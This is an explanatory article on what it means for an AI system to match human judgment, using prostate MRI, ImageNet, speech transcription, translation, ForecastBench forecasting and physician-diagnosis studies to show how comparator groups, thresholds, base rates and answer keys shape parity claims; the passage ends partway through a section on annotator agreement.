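# What it means for an AI system to match human judgment

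## What a claim of human parity says

To claim human parity is to claim that an AI system judges as well as a stated group of people, on stated cases, by a stated measure. Researchers and companies have made such claims about recognizing images, transcribing speech, translating news and reading medical scans, often under the looser name "human-level performance". The claims concern judgment tasks, in which a judge (a person or a machine) looks at a case and returns a verdict, such as a category, a score or a probability. The evidence is usually a test in which the system and some people judge the same or similar cases, and the testers compare both sets of verdicts with an answer key.

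In October 2026, a team led from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands published a study of PI-CAI-2B, an AI system that scores prostate MRI scans for signs of cancer. According to Hall's *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist* (2026), the team called the system's performance "comparable to standard-of-care radiology readings". Yesil (2026) reported the result under the headline *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*. Readers can't tell from that headline which radiologists and patients took part, what the testers measured, or how close the AI's results were to the radiologists'.

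The radiologists, with their tools, time and information, are the comparator against which the testers measure the system. For the main comparison, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025) planned to use 62 radiologists who had read 400 other scans for an earlier project, rather than the radiologists who first read these patients' scans, whom a reader would probably expect. The study's protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, describes a plan to work out how often the 62 had agreed with the final diagnosis and adjust that figure to the new patients. The choice of radiologists can change the verdict. An earlier version of the system beat those 62 on average but was only comparable to the readings that hospitals had made in everyday practice, according to The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings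 of MRI*.

The patients came in three groups with very different base rates. The base rate is the share of cases that are positive, which here means men with a clinically significant cancer. According to the protocol, it was 30% for men with suspected cancer in an international trial, 17% in a Stockholm screening trial and 4% in a London one. The study's reference standard for correct answers was the biopsy result where one existed and otherwise the consensus of at least two expert radiologists. In the Stockholm group, about two thirds of the men had no biopsy or follow-up to support the reference standard.

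The team would declare a match if the system's rate of agreement with the diagnosis was no more than five percentage points below an average radiologist's, after allowing for sampling error. The system easily met this standard, agreeing with the diagnosis for 83% of patients in the international group, compared with 67.4% for the radiologists.

Many claims come with far less detail. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that "human-level" verdicts depend on the benchmark and on the people sampled, and that small convenience samples are a common fault. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that if "human" is left unspecified, the claimant can choose a group that is easy to beat without saying so. In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, Collins (2024) examined the data behind a 2023 comparison in which raters scored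 ChatGPT's answers to medical questions well above physicians'. The physicians were replying on a Reddit forum, and their answers averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. For claims about general ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a more specific comparator, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. This sample would be the wrong comparator for prostate scans, but the description is specific enough for readers to see that.

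### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

When the verdict is yes or no, every case lands in one of four boxes. Take 100 patients of whom 30 have a significant cancer, and apply the rates that Saha and colleagues give for the 62 radiologists, counting a suspicion score of 3 or more out of 5 as a yes. In round numbers:

| | Cancer present (30) | Cancer absent (70) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist says yes | 27 hits | 29 false alarms |
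| Radiologist says no | 3 misses | 41 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of true positive cases that a judge flags, here 27 of 30, or 90%. Medical papers call it sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the share of true negative cases that a judge wrongly flags, here 29 of 70, or 41%. Medical papers usually report the remaining 59%, called specificity. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a judge gets right, here 68 of 100. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. The radiologists flag 56 patients, of whom 27 have cancer, so it is 48%. If fewer of the 100 patients had cancer, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate could stay the same, but accuracy and positive predictive value would change.

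### Four claims under one name

"Human level" can mean that a system is as accurate as people are. It can also mean equal discrimination, where the system tells positive from negative cases as well as people do, whatever threshold it uses for calling a case positive. A stricter meaning is interchangeability, where the system makes the same errors on the same cases, so that replacing a human judge with it would change nobody's verdict. Sometimes the term refers to consequences, and means that patients, applicants or readers would fare as well with the system as with human judges.

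Saha and colleagues ran a simulation that pulls accuracy and discrimination apart. They generated 1,000 cases, 30% of them positive, and several imaginary AI systems of differing quality. Their yardstick for quality was the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They gave a nearly perfect system (0.99) a lenient threshold, to match the radiologists' false-alarm rate, and a mediocre one (0.75) the threshold that best balanced its hits against its false alarms. Scaled down to 100 cases, with the radiologists alongside:

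| | Radiologists | Simulated system, AUC 0.75 | Simulated system, AUC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 27 | 19 | 30 |
| Misses | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| False alarms | 29 | 19 | 30 |
| Correct rejections | 41 | 51 | 40 |
| Right in all | 68 | 70 | 70 |

The bottom row alone makes the three look equal, although one of them misses more than a third of the cancers. Switching the nearly perfect system to the balanced threshold raises its agreement with the diagnosis from 70% to 95% of cases without making it any better at telling the patients apart. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgments, therefore measures discrimination (d′) separately from the threshold (the criterion c).

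In the October 2026 result, the protocol sets PI-CAI-2B at its balanced threshold, while the radiologists' figure comes from a threshold so cautious that they flag about four in ten of the men without significant cancer. In the simulation, a system with an AUC of 0.85 agrees with the diagnosis 77% of the time at the balanced threshold and 67% of the time at the radiologists' false-alarm rate. PI-CAI-2B had an AUC of 0.86 in the international group, where the radiologists' agreement was 67.4%. A good part of the system's 15-point lead may therefore come from the difference in thresholds, so "comparable" seems a safer word than "better".

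Interchangeability is a separate matter again. Two judges who each miss 3 of the 30 cancers may miss the same three men or six different ones, and the two-by-two table looks identical either way. The word itself needs some care, because Saha and colleagues use "interchangeability" for something weaker, namely that the system agrees with the diagnosis about as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would. A system could pass that test and still fail on patients whom nearly every radiologist gets right. (Researchers measure the stricter sense as error consistency, the overlap in two judges' failures beyond what their accuracies imply.)

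The consequences of using the system differed between the two screening groups. Hall reports that, at a stricter threshold, the system found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists in the Stockholm group but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In the London group, it found a similar number of significant cancers with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. Yet the AUC was higher in Stockholm (0.89) than in London (0.84), so it did not predict which group would have the extra biopsies. Individual hospitals also varied widely around the average AUC. Yesil notes that, of 25 sites, 28% had an AUC below 0.80 and 32% had an AUC of 0.90 or more.

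An AI system and human experts can differ in accuracy and still do the same amount of harm. If one missed cancer does as much harm as ten needless biopsies, the radiologists' 3 misses and 29 false alarms do as much harm as 59 needless biopsies. A system with 1 miss and 49 false alarms does just as much, though it is right about only 50 patients in 100. Identical verdicts can also lead to different outcomes, since a urologist may act on a colleague's flag and override the same flag from a machine.

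### Early claims about images, speech and translation

The best-known human benchmark in image recognition, an error rate of 5.1%, is one diligent person's score. It comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In ImageNet's yearly contest, systems assigned each picture to one of 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports error rates for two human annotators. The first practiced on 500 images, then labeled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The second practiced on 100, then labeled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the contest's winning classifier that year, got 6.8% of the first annotator's images wrong and 5.8% of the second's, so it did worse than the first annotator and much better than the second.

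That person and GoogLeNet also made mostly different errors. Both got 30 images wrong, compared with about 5 expected by chance, but on another 118 only one of them was wrong. Fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, accounted for 37% of the person's errors and 7% of GoogLeNet's. Small or thin objects accounted for about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the person's.

Image classifiers fell below 5.1% error long ago, and the main weakness of the comparison now is the labels used to score it. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled ImageNet's validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one category. Under the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventional classifiers and by 5–6% for multimodal language models. The original labels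 had therefore lowered the scores of some kinds of system more than others, and one can't assume that they affect a system's score and a person's equally. Harder test sets have this problem too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that about 36% of the images in one of them, ImageNet-Hard, are mislabeled.

Microsoft researchers made the early claim of human parity in speech recognition in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). They tested their system on recorded telephone calls. Its word error rate was 5.8% on calls between strangers, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers, and 11.0% on calls between friends and family, compared with 11.3%. Each test set had a little over 21,000 words, so the gap on the first set was about 21 words. The human transcripts came from a commercial transcription service. The researchers added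 the recordings to its usual work without comment, and one person transcribed each recording and another corrected it. The paper also cites error rates of 4.1 to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription of other recordings, and 5.8% might well have fallen short against people working that carefully.

Most of the machine's mistakes resembled the transcribers', with one exception: it often wrote "uh-huh" where a speaker had said "uh". It did this 29 times in the calls between strangers, compared with 4 times for the transcribers. A speaker says "uh" to keep their turn and "uh-huh" to tell the other person to go on, so the mistake reverses the signal but barely affects the overall error rate.

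Two years later, Hassan, Aue and colleagues, also at Microsoft, announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that their system had reached parity with professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for the machine's translations and the humans'. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), a reassessment of the claim, compares this with a simpler definition, that a bilingual person judges the two translations to be of equal quality. The fewer translations the raters score, the easier it is to meet the statistical definition.

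Hassan and colleagues' raters had seen one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed professional translators the same translations, both as single sentences and as whole articles. The translators judged which version better conveyed the Chinese. Excluding ties, they chose the human version in 86 of 189 judgments on sentences, which is no clear preference, and in 104 of 178 on whole articles, which is a significant one. They preferred the human version's English in both conditions. In one article about an app, the human translator had used the same English name throughout and the machine had used three, an inconsistency that no one could have noticed from a single sentence.

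These figures are out of date because speech and translation systems have improved a great deal. Current language models take in whole documents, whereas the 2018 system worked sentence by sentence. Newer claims still raise the same question about the comparator. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 304 difficult published medical cases in which an AI system diagnosed at least 80% correctly and 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists and could not use search engines or consult colleagues.

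A check of a parity claim should start with the people and the answer key, because a fault in either makes every later number unreliable. The next step is to separate discrimination from threshold, and then to consider the base rate where the system will be used and how serious each kind of mistake is. The next three questions are whether the test was large enough to show that the gap is small, whether the system and the people fail on the same cases, and whether the result would hold for different cases. Because people will often work alongside the system, the check also needs a score for the two together, as well as for each alone. Autonomy, meaning how far the system's judgment takes effect without a person reviewing it first, should be settled last because it depends on all the other answers.

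## Choosing the people to compare with

The same system can be ahead of one group of people and behind another. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a bot that ranked 33rd against 1,130 human forecasters, in the top 3%, and also 33rd against 54 highly active forecasters, in the bottom half.

An average adult is a reasonable comparison for tasks that ordinary people do, such as judging whether a message is rude, and for claims about general ability, but not for specialist work. A working professional is a suitable comparison for most decisions about whether to use a system, because the system would share or take over that person's work. For example, a hospital considering an AI system that reads medical images wants to know how it compares with the radiologists it employs, including those who are tired or recently qualified.

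Top experts show how good human judgment can get, and a developer who compares a system with them can't be accused of choosing weak competition. But they are scarce, so the comparison may rest on a few people, and it isn't always obvious who they are. One forecasting tournament about risks to humanity included both specialists in those risks and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, so subject knowledge was no better a guide to accuracy than a good track record.

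### One person or a panel

Testers can also compare a system with a panel of people, usually by taking the median of their answers (the middle one when sorted). The median is usually better than a typical member's answer, so it is harder for a system to do as well as a panel than as well as one person.

Testers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For a forecaster who believes the probability is p, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f = p, so exaggerating or hedging worsens the expected score.

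Suppose that three people forecast three events, all of which then happen:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 80% | 30% | 0.18 |
| Forecaster B | 80% | 30% | 90% | 0.18 |
| Forecaster C | 30% | 90% | 80% | 0.18 |
| Panel median | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.04 |

Each forecaster is badly wrong about one event, a different one for each, so the middle answer is always good. The panel's score is less than a quarter of any member's.

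Taking the average also helps. The squared error of the average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, so it can't exceed their average squared error. In the table, the average forecast is 67% each time and scores 0.11. The median doesn't have this guarantee, because it is wrong whenever most of the panel is wrong about an event. If all three forecasters had made their errors on the same event (an extreme case of correlated errors), combining their forecasts would have gained nothing.

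Comparing an AI system with a panel makes sense where people already decide in groups, as many cancer teams do. A panel is a higher standard than the work requires if one person normally decides.

### Tools, time and date

Testers can give people and the system the same information, which isolates their judgment, or give each whatever it would have at work, which better shows what would happen if the system took over the job. Either choice can be right, but if a restriction hurts people's performance more than the system's, testers should include a warning with the result.

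Unequal treatment of the model and the humans can be hard to spot. In an early test on 177 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952, where lower is better. But the model's score included Platt scaling, a statistical correction for forecasts that are systematically too bold or too timid, and nobody had applied it to the crowd's forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the model scored 0.0999 without the correction, worse than the crowd.

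Time limits also matter. In 2016, Microsoft compared a machine with transcribers who worked at ordinary commercial speed. Such a comparison is fair for a business choosing between the two, but it doesn't show how well people can transcribe.

Old human scores are easy to reuse, and they remain a fair comparison as long as neither the people nor the cases change. Professionals who have since started using AI tools may now do better or worse than their old scores suggest. If the test uses new cases, someone has to estimate how the original people would have done on them.

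### ForecastBench and its superforecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting, has to make that kind of estimate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. The benchmark releases new questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions" that a program generates from databases, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. The rest are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The main leaderboard gives the two halves equal weight.

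The human scores in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) come from a single round in July 2024. The researchers recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and assigned each of them 20 random questions from a set of 200. The forecasters first worked alone. About halfway through, they began a group stage in which they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer extra questions. Each question received at least three forecasts, and eight on average, and the researchers scored the median. They also surveyed 500 members of the public, who had an hour to answer 20 questions.

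The superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.096, the public's 0.121 and the best language model's 0.122. So in 2024 it would have been fair to say that AI forecast about as well as people, if "people" meant the median of a large group of amateurs. By October 2025 the public had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd, while the superforecasters were still first, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

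In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum copy of the post, one reader called that comparison a bit unfair to the model, since it sets a single forecast against the median of a crowd. The reader suggested comparing one model with one person, or a crowd with a crowd. The objection applies less to the newest entries. Cassi AI's system, which topped the leaderboard in July 2026, already combines the forecasts of several models.

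No superforecaster has answered the benchmark's questions after 2024, so the institute compares them with newer systems by adjusting for question difficulty. It measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's Brier score. For dataset questions, it fits a statistical model in which each score depends partly on the forecaster and partly on the question. Suppose one AI model scored 0.02 worse than the superforecasters on the 2024 questions, and a newer model then beat it by 0.03 on later ones. The method would put the newer model 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters, although they had never answered the same question. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of GPT-4.5 with the superforecasters relied entirely on such intermediate models.

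In July 2026, the institute tested whether the leading systems differed in accuracy from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that they are small. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these questions a better test in some ways, because they often require judgment about one-off events.

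In its announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute warned that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, replied within days. It has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its main objections can be checked against the study's design. *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared improving AI systems with human performance at a single point in time, and that the people worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. The first objection is right. The second overlooks the group stage, although a few days of discussion in the middle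 of a nine-day exercise is still very different from a standing team that revises its forecasts as news comes in.

The panels were also small by the company's standards. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted that even a basic commission gets 16 or more superforecasters per question, while the study averaged about eight. Doubling a panel of eight would probably improve its median a little. The same article argues that dataset questions, which the superforecasters had answered without preparation, now favor AI developers, who know the question types and data sources and can prepare for them.

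Good Judgment also doubts that market questions are all as novel as the institute suggests. Its examples include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A good database provides most of what a forecaster needs to answer either. None of this shows that superforecasters would win a new contest. In April, the company itself called their lead on market questions "striking", based on the same 2024 forecasts, though it also listed most of its objections then.

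Good Judgment cites outside evidence from a *Financial Times* test of forecasting US Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The company says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market's estimate was in the low 90s. They were right, but one meeting is very weak evidence. A 92% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, which is only slightly worse than the perfect score of 0.

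### What copying the market price would score

A more serious problem is that both human and AI forecasters saw the market's price before they answered a market question. Bastani and colleagues had noticed some models repeating it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of the 122 matched them exactly. The superforecasters used the price too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

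In August 2026, a forum writer worked out what a forecaster would score by copying. The calculation, by Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, uses the Brier Index, the scale on which ForecastBench now reports its results. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Perfect foresight scores 100% and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50%, but it isn't the percentage of questions that a forecaster got right. (The post also said that the index, like the Brier score, always rewards honest forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute later conceded that this was an error, which it says doesn't affect the rankings.)

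On market questions, copying the displayed price every time would score 70.93. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, roughly 5 and 6 points better than copying the price, which both could see. About three quarters of the leaderboard did no better than copying it.

Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market, question by question. 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each result would have been significant as a single test (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), and Dominus argues that they should be treated as single tests because the July dispute had already singled them out. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

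The figure of 442 is slightly unfair to the entrants. The test used the price on the day forecasts were due, but the price in the questions was ten days older. Some entries may therefore have lost only because the newer price reflected ten more days of news. The count against 70.93 doesn't have this problem, because it uses the older price.

On half of ForecastBench, the human comparison group is therefore superforecasters who have just seen the market price. That would suit a buyer whose questions all have active markets, but a company that wants to know whether its supplier will go bankrupt usually has no price to start from. There is some evidence of how much the price matters, because the institute runs its standard set of models with and without it. According to Dominus, their median market score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting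 50%. These were plain models without search tools, so Cassi's system might do far better without the price, but its market score can't show whether it does.

The reanalysis also warns against comparing index scores from different months. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although neither their forecasts nor their margin over the market in Brier points had changed. The pool of questions had become harder, which lowered the whole scale.

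### Newer human forecasts

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It doesn't seem to have reported any results by early December. On November 19, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, was still citing the July announcement when he wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance. (He also cited the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament.)

Metaculus collects new human forecasts for its FutureEval series, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with a team of the ten best bots. In the spring season, the Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions that the bots faced, all about events due by May. The Pros finished ahead by 1.25 points per question. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval that runs from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37.

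*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reported an even smaller gap. The Pros led by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), compared with 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In July, Good Judgment had cited the series as evidence that Pros were beating AI by a large margin. That was true in mid-2025, but these two seasons don't support it. They also make it less likely that stale human scores explain the July result on ForecastBench, because the bots nearly matched skilled people forecasting at the same time.

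The conclusion still depends on whether we compare teams or individuals. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Bigger teams of bots didn't help. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the Pros, which suggests that the weaker bots shared too many mistakes for a larger team to cancel them out.

### Physicians as the comparator

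Medical studies often have far fewer people to compare with. In April 2026, the journal *Science* published a test of OpenAI's o1 model on 76 cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared it with two attending physicians (fully trained doctors) at three stages of each patient's visit. At each stage, the model and the physicians worked from the written record and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it:

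| | Triage | Emergency physician's assessment | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

At triage, when the record holds the least information, o1 succeeded with 51 patients, nine more than the better of the two physicians. By admission, its lead over that physician had shrunk to two patients, while the two physicians were seven patients apart. It is hard to define "physician level" when two doctors differ from each other by more than the better one differs from the machine. A third doctor might have scored above o1 or well below both physicians.

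The two physicians were also specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine. They gave second opinions from a file without seeing the patient, whereas a doctor at triage can see how ill someone looks and hear how they breathe. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text, and that emergency decisions often concern where a patient should go and what to do immediately, for which a correct diagnosis may matter less. The result supports the fairly narrow claim that o1 gave better second opinions from the early written record than these two internists did. Current models would probably do better than o1, which was already out of date when the study appeared, but a better model wouldn't make the two physicians more representative.

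The paper also refers to a baseline of hundreds of physicians, who come from its other experiments, on written cases. Several of those experiments reused human scores from earlier studies. One earlier sample was much stronger than the emergency pair. It had 553 practitioners, chosen to be nationally representative, who estimated the probability of disease in five primary care cases. Another experiment showed how much seniority can matter. On a ten-point scale for explaining clinical reasoning, attending physicians got full marks for 28 of 80 answers and residents, who are still in training, for 16 of 72. The model, an earlier version of o1, got full marks for 78 of 80.

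In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic Performance Comparison between Generative AI and Physicians*, Takita and colleagues (2025) focused on physicians' seniority. They pooled 83 studies, in which AI models averaged 52.1% accuracy. The models were within one percentage point of non-expert physicians but about 16 points behind experts. When the researchers grouped all the physicians together, they found no significant difference from AI. The same data could therefore be reported as AI matching doctors or trailing them. The studies date from mid-2024 or earlier, so the 16-point gap is a poor guide to today's systems, but the reason for separating the two groups of physicians still applies.

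The conditions of a comparison can matter as much as the seniority of the people in it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) describes the Microsoft system that far outscored generalist physicians on 304 published cases. The system starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests step by step. To choose each step, a language model plays a panel of physicians who debate what to do next.

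It was sensible to bar the physicians from using search engines, because the cases are published and they could have looked up the answers. But generalists who are stuck on a rare disease normally read about it or refer the patient to a specialist, so the physicians' low score is weak evidence of how such patients fare in practice. The test compared a simulated panel with isolated individuals on cases that a medical journal had picked for their difficulty. A real panel that included the relevant specialists and had access to reference books that didn't contain the cases would have been a closer match.

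### Scales for the whole population

Two proposals from 2026 would use a scale that covers everyone instead of a chosen comparison group. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* would rate tasks by the share of the world's population that could do them. Each level up divides that share by a constant factor. If the factor were ten, one person in ten could do a task at level 1, and one in a thousand could do a task at level 3. A system that reliably handled level 3 tasks would have a rating that meant the same thing in every study.

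Finding out what the world's population can do is difficult. The proposal starts from published test results, such as those from the international PISA assessments of 15-year-olds, and uses language models to extrapolate from the people who took the tests to everyone else. These estimates are likely to be least reliable for groups that rarely take such tests, and there would be few results to check them against.

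*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* instead proposes collecting new scores from its representative sample of adults and reporting where a system falls within their range, separately for each mental ability, such as memory or reasoning. This avoids guessing about people nobody has tested, but it covers a narrower population. It would also show whether a system is better than half of adults or 99% of them, which the phrase "human level" doesn't specify.

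Neither scale helps much with specialist judgment. Almost any radiologist reads prostate scans better than 99% of adults, so a trainee and a leading expert would get nearly the same percentile. A scale based on powers of ten could separate them in principle, but only with scores from many specialists, and a representative sample of a thousand adults would probably contain no radiologists. A hospital would learn more from testing the system against the people who read its scans now.

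## Deciding which answers are correct

For the men in the prostate study who had no biopsy, experts decided which answers counted as correct, so the test partly measured how well the AI agreed with radiologists. A reference standard is usually stronger when it depends less on the kind of judgment being tested.

By that rule, later outcomes rank first, because a forecast comes true or doesn't regardless of what anyone thought of it. But outcomes depend partly on luck, so it takes many cases to tell a good judge from a lucky one. People also act on judgments, which can change the outcome. If a doctor rightly warns of a heart attack and treatment prevents it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. The recorded outcome may also be a stand-in for the one that matters, as when researchers count arrests because they can't count crimes.

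An independent test, such as a biopsy, comes second. A biopsy needle can miss a tumor, and then a judge who correctly identified cancer is marked wrong. Doctors also order biopsies mainly for patients who already look suspicious, so cancers that everyone overlooked are usually missing from the data.

The third option is an adjudicated panel, in which experts compare their answers and settle their disagreements. Discussion catches slips, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief that all the experts share, and the agreed answer may just be the most senior person's. A majority vote without discussion is weaker. A 5–4 split produces the same label as a 9–0 vote, which hides how uncertain the case was, and several mistaken generalists can outvote a specialist who is right.

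The last method is blind preference, in which judges choose the better of two answers without knowing which came from a machine. There is no answer key, so factual errors the judges can't spot may not affect the result. Judges may also favor longer or more fluent answers, which is a concern when ChatGPT's medical answers were four times as long as the physicians'.

The best standard for deciding which answers are correct depends on the task. Whether a message is rude depends on how people take it, so a vote among the kind of people who might receive it is about as good a standard as there is.

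### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Even a strong standard may cover only some cases. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addresses it in a study of bail in New York City.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider the risk that the defendant wouldn't return to court. Researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's age, charge and criminal record. They could check its predictions only for defendants who were released, because those in jail had no chance to miss a court date.

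One solution is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. But judges see things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. If judges jail people partly because of such things, and are right to, the jailed defendants are riskier than released ones with similar records, and the assumption makes an algorithm that would release them look better than it is.

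Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also compared lenient and strict judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 of them miss court. The algorithm then picks 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. All 90 were released, so we know which of them missed court. If 6 of those 10 did, then 12 of the other 80 did too, which is two fewer than under the strict judge with the same number of people in jail.

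The comparison can test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judges do, but it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even those judges would jail. The study's best-known figures come from a simulation that fills in the missing outcomes. In it, the algorithm cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. The 41.9% figure relies more on the filled-in outcomes, because it involves releasing many people whom judges had jailed.

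Judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violence, and an algorithm that predicts court attendance better could do worse on those aims. The researchers checked several other outcomes, including violent crime, and found gains on those too.

The same gap affects medical tests. If an AI system flags a patient whose scan radiologists had judged clear, the system may be right, but there may be no biopsy to confirm it.

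### Why human labels put a ceiling on the score

Suppose a doctor labels 100 scans and gets 90 right, and testers use those labels as the answer key. A perfect system scores 90%, while the doctor and any system that copies all the doctor's labels, including the mistakes, score 100%. No result could show that a system is better than the doctor. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, make this objection to the usual measures, such as accuracy and correlation with human labels.

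Setting the answer key by majority vote raises the score a perfect system can get, but not to 100%. If three people are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, so a perfect system scores 89.6%. Each person scores 84%, helped by their own vote counting toward the key. The system's true lead of 20 points therefore shrinks to 5.6.

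A person's score is fairer if the key leaves out that person's own labels. In this example, any two people agree 68% of the time, while the perfect system agrees with each of them 80% of the time. Human labels can therefore show that a system is better than an individual, provided that people's errors are unrelated. If all three people make the same mistake, the perfect system's correct answer is marked wrong.

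### Agreement beyond chance

Where no outcome or independent test exists, researchers often judge the quality of labels by inter-annotator agreement, which is how far people who label the same items agree beyond chance. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. If two people each call 90% of messages harmless, they would agree on 82% of the messages by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

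Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two people, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agree on 91% of the messages, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. If each had called half the messages harmless, chance agreement would be only 50%, and the same 91% would give a kappa of 0.82.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to larger groups, missing labels and ordered scales such as star ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 0.60 means people disagree 40% as much as they would if they labeled at random.

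### Leaving out one annotator at a time

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to decide whether a language model can replace a human annotator. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The tester sets one person aside and scores both that person and the model against everyone else. For a task with categories, the score on each item is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label.

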